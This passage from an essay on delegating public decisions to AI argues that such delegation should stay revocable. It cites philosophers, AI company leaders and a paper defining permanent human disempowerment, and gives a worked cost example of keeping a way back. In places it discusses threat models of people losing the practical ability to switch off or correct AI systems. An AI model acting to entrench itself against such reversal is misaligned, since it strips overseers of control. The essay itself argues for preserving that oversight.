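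The distinction is harder to apply in the cases that matter most. Deciding what to reward people for looks much more like governing than like a task, so the passage in Amodei's essay fits poorly with his reply. He did offer the idea as one possibility, however, and said the AI's judgments could derive from human values. AI research is also hard to classify. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September. Writing each piece of code is a task, but together the pieces help determine how capable the next system will be and how soon it arrives. Amodei said this process needs meaningful human supervision and may need limits.

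Catholic World News reported that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. This seems to conflict with letting machines decide life-critical cases, though that depends on what oversight requires. A person can be responsible for an automatic braking system without approving each time it brakes. It is much harder to see how anyone could be responsible in that way for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracies if their adversaries deployed them first.

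### Keeping the power to take decisions back

People who disagree about what machines should decide have reasons to agree that the decision to use them should be reversible. On Raz's account, a system loses its authority when it stops helping people act on the reasons they have, so they need a way to notice when this happens and stop following it. For Estlund, citizens remain the final authority if they can end the delegation. Brennan would want to remove a system that became incompetent, as he would an incompetent electorate. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes and Altman's call for people to stay in control both assume that voters could change their minds.

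In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish delegation from catastrophe by whether people can revoke it. They define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, which could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not meet this definition while people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

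Even someone confident in a system has a reason to pay for a way back. Suppose a country thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a system will do a job better than officials, gaining €10 million a year, and a 10 percent chance that it will do worse, losing €30 million a year. If the country can never reverse the decision, the expected gain over ten years is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = €60 million.

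If it can recognise a failure after one year and take the job back, the expected gain is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = €87 million.

The ability to revoke is worth €27 million, so it would still be worthwhile for the country to spend up to €2.7 million a year on trained staff and a working alternative. If a failure took five years to notice, the ability would be worth only €15 million. It would also be worth less if the country were more confident in the system, so the people who are most impressed by the system are likely to see the backup as a waste of money.

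Revocability can also weaken delegations that work because politicians can't easily interfere. Many countries gave their central banks independence so that governments would not cut interest rates before elections. But independence need not be permanent. UK law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval, and Parliament can change the law itself. A system that allocated hospital funds could have similar protection from daily pressure, provided that a slower and more public process could still remove the system.

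Collective delegations are also harder to end than personal ones. Someone who dislikes her assistant can cancel it, but a citizen who objects to her tax agency's software has to persuade a majority, and the software may harm only a few people. Individuals therefore still need the right to challenge a decision, even when the public can revoke the delegation.

A parliament could also keep its legal right to revoke a system's authority but lose the practical ability to use it. One expert in the Delphi study feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

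One safeguard is to have a system's mandate expire unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep the system must then argue for it, and critics have a fixed occasion to present evidence. An expiry date would do little good if nobody could pay pensions the day after a vote against renewal. The legislature would also have to fund a replacement, and have officials run part of the service without the system often enough to show that they still can.
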